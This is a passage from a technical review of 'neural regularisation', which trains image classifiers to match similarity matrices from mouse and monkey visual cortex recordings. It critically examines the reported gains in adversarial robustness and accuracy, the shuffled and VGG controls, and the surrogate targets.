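Here ρ̂ is the predicted response of neuron *a* to image *i*, and *r̂* is the value that goes into the similarity matrix. If a neuron's signal is twice its noise and the model predicts it with a correlation of 0.7, its weight is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. If another neuron's signal is half its noise and the correlation is 0.4, its weight is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The dot product of two images multiplies each neuron's weighted responses to both, so the weight is squared. For predicted responses of the same size, the reliable neuron therefore contributes 49 times as much as the unreliable one. A target computed from 8,000 cells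 may depend mainly on a much smaller number.

The classifier's target is therefore the output of another artificial network, which Li and colleagues fitted to mouse responses. Anything in the recordings that a three-layer convolutional network can't capture is missing from the target. The target may also reflect some of the tendencies that a small convolutional network has regardless of its training data.

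### The training loss

The classifier was an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet18), and its loss has two terms:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{similarity}},\qquad L_{\text{similarity}}=\left[\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\mathrm{CNN}}_{ij}\right)-\operatorname{arctanh}\left(S^{\mathrm{neural}}_{ij}\right)\right]^{2}$$

*L*_task is the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. *L*_similarity, the neural regulariser, compares the network's similarity for images *i* and *j* with the target's, and α sets the regulariser's weight. The function arctanh(*s*) is ½ ln((1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the range from −1 to 1 over the whole number line. Statisticians use the same transformation to make correlations roughly normally distributed.

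In the three-image example from the previous section, the neural similarity of images A and B was 0.89. If the network's similarity for them is 0.5, the two arctanh values are 1.44 (using the unrounded neural value, 0.894) and 0.55, and the squared difference is about 0.80. The same gap near the middle of the range, between a network similarity of 0 and a neural similarity of 0.394, gives a squared difference of only about 0.17. The loss is therefore most sensitive to pairs whose neural similarity is close to 1 or −1.

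The stretched copy of the two neurons, which scored almost 1 under RSA and CKA, would have a loss of 0.93 for images A and B, 0.06 for A and C, and 1.27 for B and C.

At each training step, Li and colleagues passed a batch of grayscale pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, through the network and computed the classification loss. They then passed through a batch of pairs of the photographs the mice had seen, computed the similarity loss, and adjusted the weights using the gradient of both losses. Adding the similarity loss roughly doubled the training time, to about 4.5 hours on one graphics card.

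The network learns to label only the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the similarity target covers only the photographs shown to the mice. Both sets pass through the same filters, so any gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 must come from filters that the photographs helped to shape.

The main results use α = 20, which weights the regulariser heavily. If every pair in a batch were as far off as in the 0.80 example, and the loss averages over pairs, the regulariser would add 16 to the total loss. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten categories has a classification loss of only 2.3. Early in training, the network is probably trained much more strongly to match the mouse data than to classify images.

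### How one layer takes over

The network's similarity is a weighted average over five of its layers, and the weights come from a softmax:

$$\gamma_k=\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_m e^{g_m}}$$

Training adjusts the five numbers *g*. The softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, so one layer's weight can grow only if others shrink. If one layer matches the target slightly better, training increases its weight. That layer then receives a larger part of the similarity gradient, which makes it match better still. Li and colleagues say this competition is why one layer usually ends up with nearly all the weight.

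They report the final weights for several values of α, with two or three runs each. When α was 2 or 4, every run ended with all the weight on layer 5. At 8, the weights averaged 0.33 for layer 5 and 0.67 for layer 9, and at 16 they averaged 0.67 and 0.33. At 32, layers 1 and 5 averaged 0.5 each. Layers 13 and 17 never kept any weight. The regulariser therefore mostly shapes the early features and leaves the later layers free to use them for classification.

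Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, reused the code with a target they computed from the images alone. The weight again fell on layers 1 and 5, averaging 0.62 and 0.38 over seven runs. This is a further reason not to read the weighting as a sign that V1 corresponds to the early layers.

### Accuracy on noisy images

Li and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. At the highest level, 0.08, a ResNet18 without any regulariser labelled about 20% of the images correctly, where chance is 10%. With the neural regulariser, accuracy was about 50%, though accuracy on clean images dropped slightly. If the noise level is a standard deviation on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.08 shifts a typical pixel by about 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy on noisy images also rose steadily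 with α, which is good evidence that the regulariser caused the improvement.

Two kinds of control network were trained with the same loss but different targets. The shuffled target was a random permutation of the neural similarity matrix. The VGG target was the similarity matrix of one layer of VGG19, a 19-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. That layer was chosen because earlier research had found it the most similar to V1. Both controls did better on noisy images than the network without a regulariser, but worse than the network with the neural target. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than mouse vision.

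Similarities computed from the raw recordings, without the response model, gave no comparable boost. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the noise in single showings. But the result would look the same if part of the benefit came from the response model itself, for example because a small convolutional network tends to learn smooth and simple features. Separating the two explanations would require a target with little noise and no response model. Li and colleagues had repeats for only 100 photographs, too few to build such a target on the same scale.

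The original submission covered only ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and a reviewer asked for other datasets and architectures. The published version adds a 34-layer ResNet on grayscale CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten. The pattern was the same, but this experiment compared only the neural target, the shuffled target and training without a regulariser. The VGG comparison was therefore made only with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using five training runs per target, each with different random starting weights.

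### Adversarial perturbations and the controls

To measure adversarial robustness, Li and colleagues took 1,000 test images and searched for the smallest perturbation of each that made the network give any wrong label. The robustness score is the median size of these perturbations, so a higher score means a more robust network.

They used projected gradient descent for the L-infinity norm and a gradient-based boundary attack for the L2 norm. The boundary attack starts from a picture that the network puts in another category and moves in a straight line towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the label changes. It then uses gradients to follow the boundary to the point nearest the original. They tried many settings for both attacks and kept whichever worked best against each network.

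The table gives the medians and each control's gain as a percentage of the neural target's gain. For example, the shuffled target's gain under L-infinity is 0.003 − 0.0025 = 0.0005, which is about 56% of the neural target's gain of 0.0034 − 0.0025 = 0.0009.

| Target | Median L-infinity | Share of neural gain | Median L2 | Share of neural gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0% | 0.09 | 0% |
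| Shuffled | 0.003 | 56% | 0.11 | 50% |
| VGG | 0.0028 | 33% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Neural | 0.0034 | 100% | 0.13 | 100% |

These shares are rough because Li and colleagues rounded the medians. An L2 median of 0.11 could be anything from 0.105 to 0.115, and the other two values in the calculation are just as uncertain, so the true L2 share for either control could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Under L-infinity, the share could be 44% to 67% for the shuffled target, if 0.003 means 0.0030, and 22% to 44% for the VGG target. Random variation between training runs would widen these ranges.

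Despite the rounding, the neural target did best under both norms, and a substantial part of its gain also appeared with the shuffled target, in which the photographs no longer had their own neural similarities. It is much less clear which control did better, since the shuffled target was slightly ahead under L-infinity and the two tied under L2.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. The neural target raised the median by 36% under L-infinity and 44% under L2, but all four L-infinity medians are below 0.0039, which is one brightness step of an ordinary image on a scale from 0 to 1. For a typical image, an attacker could still fool the best of these networks by changing each pixel by less than one step.

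The controls also call for caution because Li and colleagues give a single value of α, 20, for their main results and describe no separate tuning for the shuffled and VGG targets. The supplement compares values of α only for the neural target, where they made a large difference, so 20 might suit one target better than another. Similarities in a VGG layer may also cover a different range from the mouse similarities, and the same α would then have a stronger or weaker effect on training. It would be fairer to vary α for every target and compare the networks at equal accuracy on clean images. The neural target might well still perform best, but its advantage could be larger or smaller.

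### Further attacks and gradient masking

After submitting the paper, Li and colleagues ran a broader set of attacks on newer versions of their networks, for which they had improved the response model and given reliable neurons even more weight. They ran each attack five times per setting on 1,000 images, kept the smallest perturbation found for each image and averaged these. They tested networks trained with no regulariser, with the shuffled target and with the neural target, but not with the VGG target.

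They also added two norms. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, and L0 is the number of pixels that change. An L0 attack can change only a few pixels, but it may turn them from black to white, which people easily notice.

The supplement text and the figure caption give inconsistent accounts of the results. The text reports a marked increase in robustness under L1, L2 and L-infinity, and says that the attacks worked equally well on all the networks under L0. The caption lists L0, L1 and L-infinity as the norms under which robustness improved.

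The discrepancy matters because the paper's argument against gradient masking relies on the L0 result. L0 attacks also follow gradients, so they should have failed if the neural regulariser had merely made the gradients useless. According to the text, they did not fail. If the caption is right and robustness did increase under L0, the argument's premise is false.

Attias and colleagues trained new networks with the original code and neural data, using six scans instead of eight. They tested the networks with a boundary attack, which sees only a network's decisions. The neural regulariser increased the size of the perturbation needed, and gradient masking could not have caused this because the attack uses no gradients. But they ran the attack for only 50 steps, compared with 10,000 in another part of their study, so the perturbations were probably far from the smallest possible.

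The regulariser did not help against SimBA, another black-box attack. SimBA changes one pixel, or one frequency component, at a time and keeps the change if the network becomes less confident in the correct label. Changing single pixels somewhat resembles an L0 attack, so this failure fits the supplement's text better than the caption. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the gain clearly depends on the type of attack.

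Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They attacked a ResNet18 trained with the mouse regulariser, again on grayscale CIFAR-10. Half the attacks succeeded at an L-infinity budget of 2.89/255, more than double the 1.25/255 for an unregularised network. The 2019 medians had risen by only 36%.

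The absolute perturbation sizes in the two studies are not comparable. In the 2023 study, the attacker had to make the network give a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which usually takes a larger perturbation than causing just any error. The regularised network was also more accurate on common corruptions and slightly less accurate on clean images. The study compared it only with an unregularised network, so it is unclear how much of the larger gain a shuffled or VGG target would have produced.

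### Comparison with adversarial training

Li and colleagues compare their network with the leading adversarially trained network of the time. The median L-infinity perturbation was 0.0034 for their network and 0.029 for the adversarially trained one, about 8.5 times as large. The unregularised network's median was 0.0025, so the neural regulariser achieved roughly 3% of the gain that adversarial training did.

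They argue in their defence that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and targets one norm, whereas the neural regulariser was not designed for robustness. They also argue that adversarially trained networks do badly under norms they were not trained on, citing earlier work on handwritten digits. This second argument would be stronger if the neural regulariser gave useful protection under some norm, but the L2 median was only 0.13 with it, compared with 0.09 without it.

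Adversarial training has since become much stronger. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by the share of CIFAR-10 test images they still label correctly under attack. The L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, according to Codesota's *RobustBench CIFAR-10 Linf*. As of April 2026, the top network, published in 2024, labelled 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly. Its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images.

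The runner-up adds a filtering step to an adversarially trained network from the same 2024 work. Its score of 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attacks would have put it first, but another attack reduced the score to 73.10%.

These percentages are not medians, but they can be compared roughly with the mouse results. If 73.71% of images are still classified correctly at a budget of 0.031, the median smallest perturbation must be greater than 0.031, which is more than nine times the 0.0034 that Li and colleagues reported. In the 2023 study, the smallest perturbations for the mouse-regularised network averaged 3.09/255, with a standard deviation of 1.61/255. A budget of 8/255 is about three standard deviations above that average, so the network would probably classify very few images correctly at that budget. The mouse experiments used grayscale images and the leaderboard uses colour,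 but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Li and colleagues suggest that combining the neural regulariser with adversarial training could produce a stronger defence than either alone. In the simulation by Mineault and colleagues, however, the combination beat adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point, even with a robust, noise-free artificial teacher.

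## What shuffled and VGG targets control for

The shuffled and VGG targets each keep some properties of the mouse target and remove others, so interpreting the partial gains they gave requires knowing which properties each keeps.

A good control matches the neural target in everything except the property under test. One such property is the link between each photograph and the response it evoked. If a target without that link improves robustness just as much, the improvement does not depend on how the mouse brain responds to particular photographs. If it improves robustness less, the link probably matters, provided the control differs in no other relevant way.

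A partial gain is harder to interpret. The neural target's L-infinity gain was 0.0009, and the shuffled target's was 0.0005. The remaining 0.0004 measures the contribution of the mouse data only if the effects of image information and a general constraint are additive. The image information in the mouse data might raise the median perturbation by 0.0007 on its own, but by only 0.0004 in a network that a general constraint has already made more robust. Subtracting the control's gain would then understate what the mouse data can do.

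The error can also go the other way, because a shuffled target may do harm. Pirlot and colleagues regularised a classifier with monkey recordings and found that their shuffled control did worse than random numbers under strong attacks. They suspect, but did not test, that the mismatched recordings worked against the features the classifier was learning from the images. If they are right, comparing the real data with the shuffled target overstates the real data's value.

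The shuffled target tests whether information about the images matters. Even a clean advantage over it would not show that this information must come from a brain, because similarities computed from VGG, or simply from the pixels, are also linked to the photographs. Testing whether the brain is necessary requires a different control.

### Ways to shuffle a target

Researchers use "shuffled" for several procedures. Suppose two neurons have centred responses of (2, 1) to image A, (1, 2) to B, (−1, −2) to C and (−2, −1) to D. The neurons' responses have a correlation of 0.8 across the images. The table gives their similarity matrix and an example of how each shuffle can affect it. The matrix's eigenvalues, together called the spectrum, show how the variation between images divides among independent directions.

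| Target | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Whole responses permuted | −0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | 3.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Each neuron permuted separately | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| Matrix entries permuted | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | 2.97, 1.80, 0.22, −0.99 |

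Permuting whole responses across images gives most images the response that another image evoked. The similarities keep their values but move to other pairs of images, so the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix stay the same. The correlations between neurons also stay the same, and only the link between images and responses is lost. Pirlot and colleagues appear to have used this shuffle, since they describe permuting the image labels of the recordings.

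Permuting each neuron's responses separately destroys more of the structure in the data. In the table, the first neuron's responses stay in place and the second neuron's become 1, −2, 2 and −1. Each neuron keeps the same set of firing rates, but the correlation between the two falls from 0.8 to 0. Four of the six similarities become 0, and the eigenvalues become more even. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) applied this shuffle to recordings from monkey V1.

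The shuffle's effect depends on the number of neurons. With *n* independent neurons and centred responses, cosines typically differ from 0 by about 1/√*n*. That is 0.16 for 39 neurons, the average number recorded together in the monkey data, but only 0.011 for the 8,000 in a mouse scan. The mouse figure would be somewhat higher if a few reliable neurons dominated. The shuffle would therefore turn the mouse target into a nearly blank matrix, in which almost all pairs of photographs are equally dissimilar.

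Permuting the matrix entries moves each similarity to a random pair without using the responses, so the result may be a matrix that no set of responses can produce. In the last row of the table, A and B have a cosine of 0.8, as do B and C, so the angle within each pair is about 37 degrees. A and C can then be at most about 74 degrees apart, which means their cosine must be at least 0.28, but the target gives −0.8. The negative eigenvalue also shows that the target is impossible, because a matrix of cosines never has one.

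Under the arctanh loss from the mouse experiment, a network trained on those three pairs can do no better than similarities of 0.5 for AB and BC and −0.5 for AC, which leaves a minimum loss of about 0.30 per pair.

With thousands of images, a matrix with permuted entries is almost certain to be unattainable. If the similarities average about zero and have a standard deviation of *s*, the smallest eigenvalue for *N* images is roughly

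$$\lambda_{\min}\approx 1-2s\sqrt{N}$$

For 5,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.1, this is about −13.

Gaussian surrogates replace the recorded responses with random numbers that match only their mean and variance. Federer and colleagues drew 39 numbers for each image, with a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.582, as in their V1 recordings. To check whether matching V1 mattered, they drew a second set with the same standard deviation but a mean of 5.

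However, they did not centre the responses before computing cosines, so changing the mean also changed the similarities. For random vectors with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average cosine is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

This gives 0.42 for the first set and 0.99 for the second. A network can match the second target only by responding almost identically to every image, so it is unsurprising that Federer and colleagues found it less useful. Their comparison shows that some random targets are worse than others, but it is weaker evidence that a good target needs the statistics of V1.

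### The shuffle in the mouse experiment

*Learning from brains how to regularize machines* describes its control only as a "shuffled" or "random" similarity matrix. The patent application on the method, *Learning From Biological Systems How To Regularize Machine-learning* (Bethge, Li and colleagues, 2022), uses the same words. One of the paper's three reviewers praised the randomised matrix, but none of them asked how it had been randomised.

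The wording suggests that Li and colleagues shuffled the matrix itself and not the responses of individual neurons. They could have moved its rows and columns together, which amounts to permuting whole responses, or they could have moved individual entries. They compare the shuffled matrix to the output of a poorly trained response model. This fits the first method slightly better, because even a poor model gives a matrix that some set of responses could produce, and shuffling individual entries may not. Their published descriptions don't specify the method, but the code they released should.

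If the shuffle moved rows and columns together, the shuffled target had the same values and spectrum as the neural target, so the neural target's advantage must come from its link to the photographs. If the shuffle moved individual entries, the shuffled target was probably also impossible to match, and part of the neural target's advantage could come simply from being consistent.

The amount of training also matters. Li and colleagues made 40 passes through the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set in batches of 64, which takes about 31,000 steps. They used equal numbers of images for the classification and similarity parts of training, so each step would have included 32 pairs of images. That makes about a million pairs in total, or 8% of the 12.5 million possible pairs.

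A network could not have memorised permuted entries for pairs it never saw. But each photograph would have appeared about 400 times, so if each had kept one wrong response throughout training, the network could in principle have memorised those responses, though its early layers may not be flexible enough.

### Why a meaningless target might help

It is not obvious why the shuffled target helped at all. Li and colleagues agreed with their reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, that the principle behind neural regularisation was the central question, but wrote that they had no final answer yet.

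One possibility is that a shuffled target spreads representations apart. Suppose the network has not memorised the shuffle. The target value *t* for a pair is then unrelated to what the two photographs show. If *c* is the network's similarity for that pair, with both numbers already transformed by arctanh, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-t)^2\right]=(c-\bar t)^2+\mathrm{Var}(t)$$

Training cannot change the target's variance, so it can only move the network's similarities towards the target's average, *t̄*. This average should be close to zero because the neural responses are centred, so the shuffled target would push the network to give unrelated responses to different photographs, regardless of their content.

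Attias and colleagues use this effect deliberately in a target computed from pixels. The target is zero for image pairs of moderate or low similarity, and they say these zeros push the network towards orthogonal representations, meaning responses at right angles to each other. The target also marks very similar pairs as similar, so its success does not show that the zeros are responsible. Li and colleagues did not compare their shuffled target with a target of zeros.

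There is also reason to doubt this explanation. A network has to amplify the small differences between two photographs that look nearly the same to give them unrelated responses, which should make it easier to fool.

A second possibility is that any demanding extra objective helps. The regulariser probably dominates early training, so it could stop the early layers from learning fragile details of the training images. Federer and colleagues tested a version of this idea by replacing the V1 target with arbitrary ones, and concluded that a constraint alone was not enough. But they measured accuracy on clean images, not robustness to altered ones, and one of their arbitrary targets required nearly identical responses to every image. Their result therefore leaves open whether this idea explains robustness.

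Federer and colleagues also examined whether the regulariser works by making the network's activity more varied. They measured how much each unit's activity varied across test images in the layer matched to V1. This variance kept rising as they gave the regulariser more weight, but accuracy rose only until the similarity loss was a tenth of the classification loss, then fell. More varied activity therefore cannot fully explain the gain in accuracy. These measurements used the real V1 target, so they provide little direct evidence about shuffled targets.

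The spectrum, or how variance is distributed across the components of activity, is another candidate. Pirlot and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Nassar and colleagues trained networks so that the variance of the *n*th component of their activity was proportional to 1/*n*. Stringer and colleagues had reported this pattern in visual cortex the year before. The networks became more robust to adversarial attacks, but they were tested only on handwritten digits. Matching a general statistical property of brain activity may therefore help even without information about how the brain responds to particular images.

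Permuting whole responses preserves the target's spectrum, which could explain why a shuffled target helps, but only if the network takes on that spectrum. According to the equation above, a network that has not memorised the shuffle moves towards equal similarities for all pairs, which would give it a flat spectrum instead. Measuring the spectrum of a network trained on the shuffled target would test this explanation.

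### VGG as an alternative teacher

The VGG target still depends on the photographs but contains no mouse data. Li and colleagues computed it from conv3-1, the fifth convolutional layer of VGG19. If it had worked as well as the neural target, features from any good classifier might have been enough.

This is a form of teacher-student training, in which a network learns from another network's responses as well as from labels. Li and colleagues cite *Representational distance learning for deep neural networks*, by McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016), as a related method that uses another network in place of a brain. A teacher's similarities add information that category labels lack, because they show which pictures are nearly alike and which are very different. According to Federer and colleagues, earlier studies had already improved small student networks by matching them to larger teachers. The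 neural regulariser uses a mouse as the teacher in the same way, so the VGG target could be expected to help at least a little.

The VGG target helped less than the mouse target, which is evidence against the idea that any learned features would work equally well. This result is much weaker evidence that the useful information has to come from a brain.

The choice of layer limits what the VGG control can show. Li and colleagues chose conv3-1 for its reported similarity to V1, citing *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, by Cadena and colleagues (2019), so the control is itself partly brain-like. If it had matched the mouse target, the result would not have shown whether the benefit came from learned features in general or from features that resemble those of V1.

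The resemblance may also be weaker than it sounds. The 2019 work was about how well networks predict the responses of monkey neurons, as its title indicates. A layer can predict neurons well through a linear readout and still have quite different similarities, as the stretched copy of the two neurons showed. The best predictor of macaque V1 might therefore have a similarity matrix unlike that of mouse V1, and Li and colleagues do not report how closely the two targets agreed. Federer and colleagues used a different layer, matching V1 to the third convolutional layer of VGG-16, also because earlier work had found it the most similar.

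VGG was also trained to classify ordinary photographs without any defence against adversarial perturbations, so a student that copies its similarities may copy some of its weaknesses. In the simulation by Mineault and colleagues, students became more robust by matching an artificial teacher that was itself robust. The mouse target may therefore have outperformed VGG because VGG is a poor source of robustness, not because VGG is artificial. This matters less if VGG's weaknesses arise mostly after its fifth layer.

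Finally, the similarities in the two targets may differ in spread. Li and colleagues say that the similarities from their response model made a better training target than those from the recordings because they covered a wider range. A wider range could also make the mouse target better than the VGG target.

Suppose a typical similarity is 0.3 or −0.3 in the neural target, but only 0.1 or −0.1 in the VGG target. A network that sets all its similarities to zero would have a loss per pair of 0.096 for the neural target and 0.010 for the VGG target, or 1.9 and 0.2 after multiplying by α = 20. Learning the neural target's structure could therefore reduce the loss by almost ten times as much as learning the VGG target's. These spreads are invented, but Li and colleagues describe no step that would have made the real ones equal. Permuting whole responses avoids the problem because it keeps every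 similarity value.

### Fairer controls

A better test of whether the benefit is specific to biological vision would take the target similarities from a robust artificial network, such as an early layer of an adversarially trained one. If those similarities helped as much as the mouse's, the useful property would be robustness, and a brain would be one possible source of it. If the mouse target still did better, the case for something specific to biological vision would be much stronger.

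A target computed from an untrained network would test whether learning matters. Even with random filters, a convolutional network tends to respond similarly to similar images, so the target would still reflect the photographs but contain nothing learned from labels or neurons. The most informative choice would be the response model before any training on mouse data. If that target worked as well as the neural one, the benefit would come from the design of a small convolutional network rather than from the recordings.

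A third control would give the VGG target the spectrum of the neural one. Any similarity matrix can be split into eigenvectors *U*, which are patterns across the images, and eigenvalues Λ, which set the strength of each pattern. One would keep VGG's patterns and replace their strengths:

$$S^{\mathrm{matched}}=U_{\mathrm{VGG}}\,\Lambda_{\mathrm{neural}}\,U_{\mathrm{VGG}}^{T}$$

Matching the spectrum also equalises the overall spread of the similarities, because the squared entries of such a matrix have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues. Each image's similarity with itself would no longer be exactly 1, and rescaling the matrix to fix that would slightly change the spectrum. If the matched target still performed worse than the neural one, neither the spectrum nor the spread could explain the gap, so it would have to come from which photographs the mouse brain treats as alike.

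Li and colleagues ran none of these controls. All three controls could use the photographs the mice had already seen, so running them would require more computation but no new recordings.

### Shuffling images to test a similarity score

Shuffling is also useful when researchers only measure neural similarity and do not train on it. They need to know what score two unrelated systems would get, which is often well above zero. For random responses from *p* neurons and *q* network units to *N* images, CKA is about

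$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{p+N}\cdot\frac{q}{q+N}}$$

With 100 neurons, 1,000 units and 100 images, this gives 0.67. A measured score of 0.7 would be barely above chance, even though it looks high on a scale from 0 to 1.

A permutation test estimates the chance level from the data. The researcher leaves the network's responses as they are, randomly reassigns the neural responses to images, and computes the score again. Repeating this thousands of times gives the distribution of scores to expect if the two systems had nothing in common beyond their general statistics. If *b* of *m* shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

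$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

For linear predictivity, the researcher has to refit the readout after every shuffle, because the flexibility of the fit helps raise the chance score.

The shuffle must move whole images, not individual similarities. Suppose a network reproduces all six similarities in the first row of the earlier table. Four images can be arranged in 24 ways, and four of those arrangements give the same matrix, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Shuffling the six similarities individually gives 720 arrangements, of which eight leave the matrix unchanged, or one in 90. That is below the usual threshold of one in 20, but it is misleading because similarities that share an image cannot vary independently. Most of the 720 arrangements could never come from real responses.

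Beating the chance distribution shows only that images with similar neural responses also tend to have similar responses in the network. Raw pixel values would probably pass the same test against V1, so showing that the network shares more than this with the brain requires comparing it with pixels or an untrained network on the same images.

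## Repeating the experiment with monkey and human recordings

Li and colleagues recorded only from V1 in mice, which see poorly. Other groups have since trained classifiers on recordings from monkeys, whose vision is much closer to human vision, and on human brain scans. Most also trained on surrogates, targets that keep some statistics of the recordings but lose the link between images and responses.

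A gain can be credited to the neural data only if a network trained with the real recordings outperforms both one trained with a surrogate and one trained with no neural regulariser. The last comparison is needed because the surrogate may make a network worse. Accuracy on clean images and robustness to altered ones are also separate measures, and surrogates have come much closer to matching the real data on accuracy than on robustness.

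### Accuracy on clean images

Federer and colleagues used another laboratory's recordings from V1 of three anaesthetised monkeys. Over ten sessions, electrode arrays recorded 392 neurons while the monkeys were shown 270 natural images for a tenth of a second each. Federer and colleagues averaged the similarity matrices from the ten sessions into one target. They then trained CORnet-Z, a small four-stage classifier, to label CIFAR-100 images while matching the target at its V1 stage. They applied the similarity loss for only the first 10 of 100 passes through the training images, and kept it at a fixed fraction of the classification loss. Each result is an average over ten random initialisations.

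With the best fraction, 0.1, the monkey recordings raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.7%. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a training method that adjusts its own step sizes, raised it nearly as much, to 49.2% without neural data. Adding the recordings then brought it to 50.1%, a gain of only 0.9 points. With a different activation function, the gap between the networks without and with neural data was wider, 41.8% against 47%, but it was not statistically significant.

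The real target did slightly better than the shuffled one, and both Gaussian targets did worse than the real one. Federer and colleagues got similar results with the regulariser ten times weaker and ten times stronger, so a badly chosen weight probably doesn't explain why the Gaussian targets did worse. Li and colleagues describe no such check for their controls.

Federer and colleagues also looked at the kinds of error the networks made. CIFAR-100 groups its hundred categories into 20 superclasses, so a network that mistakes a mouse for a hamster still has the right superclass, small mammals. Without neural data, 22.8% of errors stayed within the right superclass. The figure was 23.9% with either the real V1 target or the shuffled one, so on this measure the monkeys' responses to particular images added nothing. It was 23.7% for Gaussian data with the mean of V1 and 22.6% for Gaussian data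 with a different mean.

In another experiment, they gave wrong labels to between 10% and 50% of the training images. Networks with the V1 target performed better than networks without it. But when they tested random targets with V1's statistics at 10% wrong labels, those also improved performance over having no target. This is a kind of robustness to bad training data, but they did not test robustness to altered images.

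Pirlot and colleagues got a larger gain from the same recordings. They included the monkeys' responses to simple gratings, for a total of 956 images, and averaged each response over 20 showings. They also replaced similarity matching with deep CCA, which uses two small trainable networks. CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, averaged over five runs. The paper reports 49.5% as the older method's best result.

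The best network trained on shuffled recordings came within 0.4 points of the best one trained on real recordings. Shuffled data therefore produced at least 4.5 points of the 4.9-point gain, or over 90%. Random numbers with the mean and spread of V1 came next, followed closely by random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Pirlot and colleagues point out that targets more similar to brain data ranked higher, but the differences are small.

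The real data did make errors more likely to fall within the right superclass. The share that did so rose from about 22% to about 26%, and superclass accuracy rose from 59% to 64.5%. None of the surrogates reached as high a share of such errors, whereas Federer and colleagues had found a tie between real and shuffled data.

The accuracy gain nearly disappeared in a stronger classifier. When Pirlot and colleagues applied their regulariser to a 50-layer ResNet, accuracy rose from 68.14% to 68.61% at the best weight, over three runs. Larger weights reduced accuracy below that of the unregularised network. They suspect that ResNet-50 already forms fairly brain-like representations and has less to learn from the recordings. A simpler possibility is that the recordings aid training in general, and so help less when the training procedure is already good. The ResNet-50 runs used randomly flipped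 and rotated images and a decreasing step size. The gain that Federer and colleagues saw also shrank with Adam, which fits this explanation.

When Federer and colleagues used recordings from two later visual areas, V4 and IT, as targets for the deeper stages of CORnet-Z, accuracy fell below that of the network trained without neural data. Using the V1 target at the V4 stage also lowered accuracy slightly, and using it at the IT stage lowered it much more. They caution that they may not have found the right weight or training length for the V4 and IT data, and that the laboratory that made those recordings had normalised them differently.

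### Why surrogates came so close

The average similarity in each target may explain much of the ranking in Federer and colleagues' results. They did not centre the responses, so the cosine between two images depends heavily on each neuron's average firing rate. For example, two neurons with average rates of 0.2 and 0.8 have a mean squared rate of 0.34, whereas two neurons that both average 0.5 have a mean squared rate of 0.25. A higher mean squared rate makes the responses to two unrelated images look more alike.

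Shuffling each neuron separately leaves its average rate unchanged, so the average dot product between images stays exactly as in the real data, and the average cosine stays close. The Gaussian target with V1's mean gives every neuron the same average rate, so its similarities are lower on average. The other Gaussian target has similarities near 0.99, far higher than in the real data. If only average similarity mattered, the real and shuffled targets would perform equally well and both Gaussian targets would do worse, which is nearly what happened. Federer and colleagues themselves suggest that the target may help the network learn a useful distribution of activity. They did not test average similarity separately, and it would not explain the real data's small lead over the shuffled data.

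Deep CCA has a different weakness: it can fit noise. Pirlot and colleagues described each of the 956 images by 800 numbers, 80 from each recording session. A weighted sum of 800 random numbers per image can reproduce about 84% (800/955) of the variance in any pattern across the images. The small network that processes the recordings is more flexible than a weighted sum, so it could make shuffled or random data closely match what the classifier's V1 stage already produces.

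If this happened, the regulariser had little effect on which images the classifier treats as similar. It would mainly have pushed the V1 stage to carry ten uncorrelated signals that vary from image to image, and any of the four targets could do that. Measuring the correlation on held-out images would show how much of the match generalises beyond the training set.

### Single-step attacks

Real and shuffled recordings differed more when Pirlot and colleagues tested the networks on adversarial images. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

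$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

Under moderately strong attacks, the network trained on real recordings labelled more images correctly than the one trained on shuffled recordings, although the two were almost equally accurate on clean images. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the brain's detailed responses to images, and not only their general statistics, contribute to robustness.

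This comparison used a regulariser weight of 0.5 for the real data and 0.75 for the shuffled data, the values that gave the best accuracy in each case. The different weights could have affected robustness, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the real data also did best at lower strengths when Pirlot and colleagues compared all four targets at a weight of 0.75.

Up to an attack strength of 0.75 on Pirlot and colleagues' scale, the networks regularised with real and shuffled data both beat the unregularised one. Beyond that, the network with real data stayed slightly ahead of the unregularised network, while the one with shuffled data fell below it. In the comparison of all four targets, standard normal noise overtook the real recordings at a strength of about 2.5. These last results matter less, because Pirlot and colleagues note that the strongest attacks leave images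 that no network can recognise.

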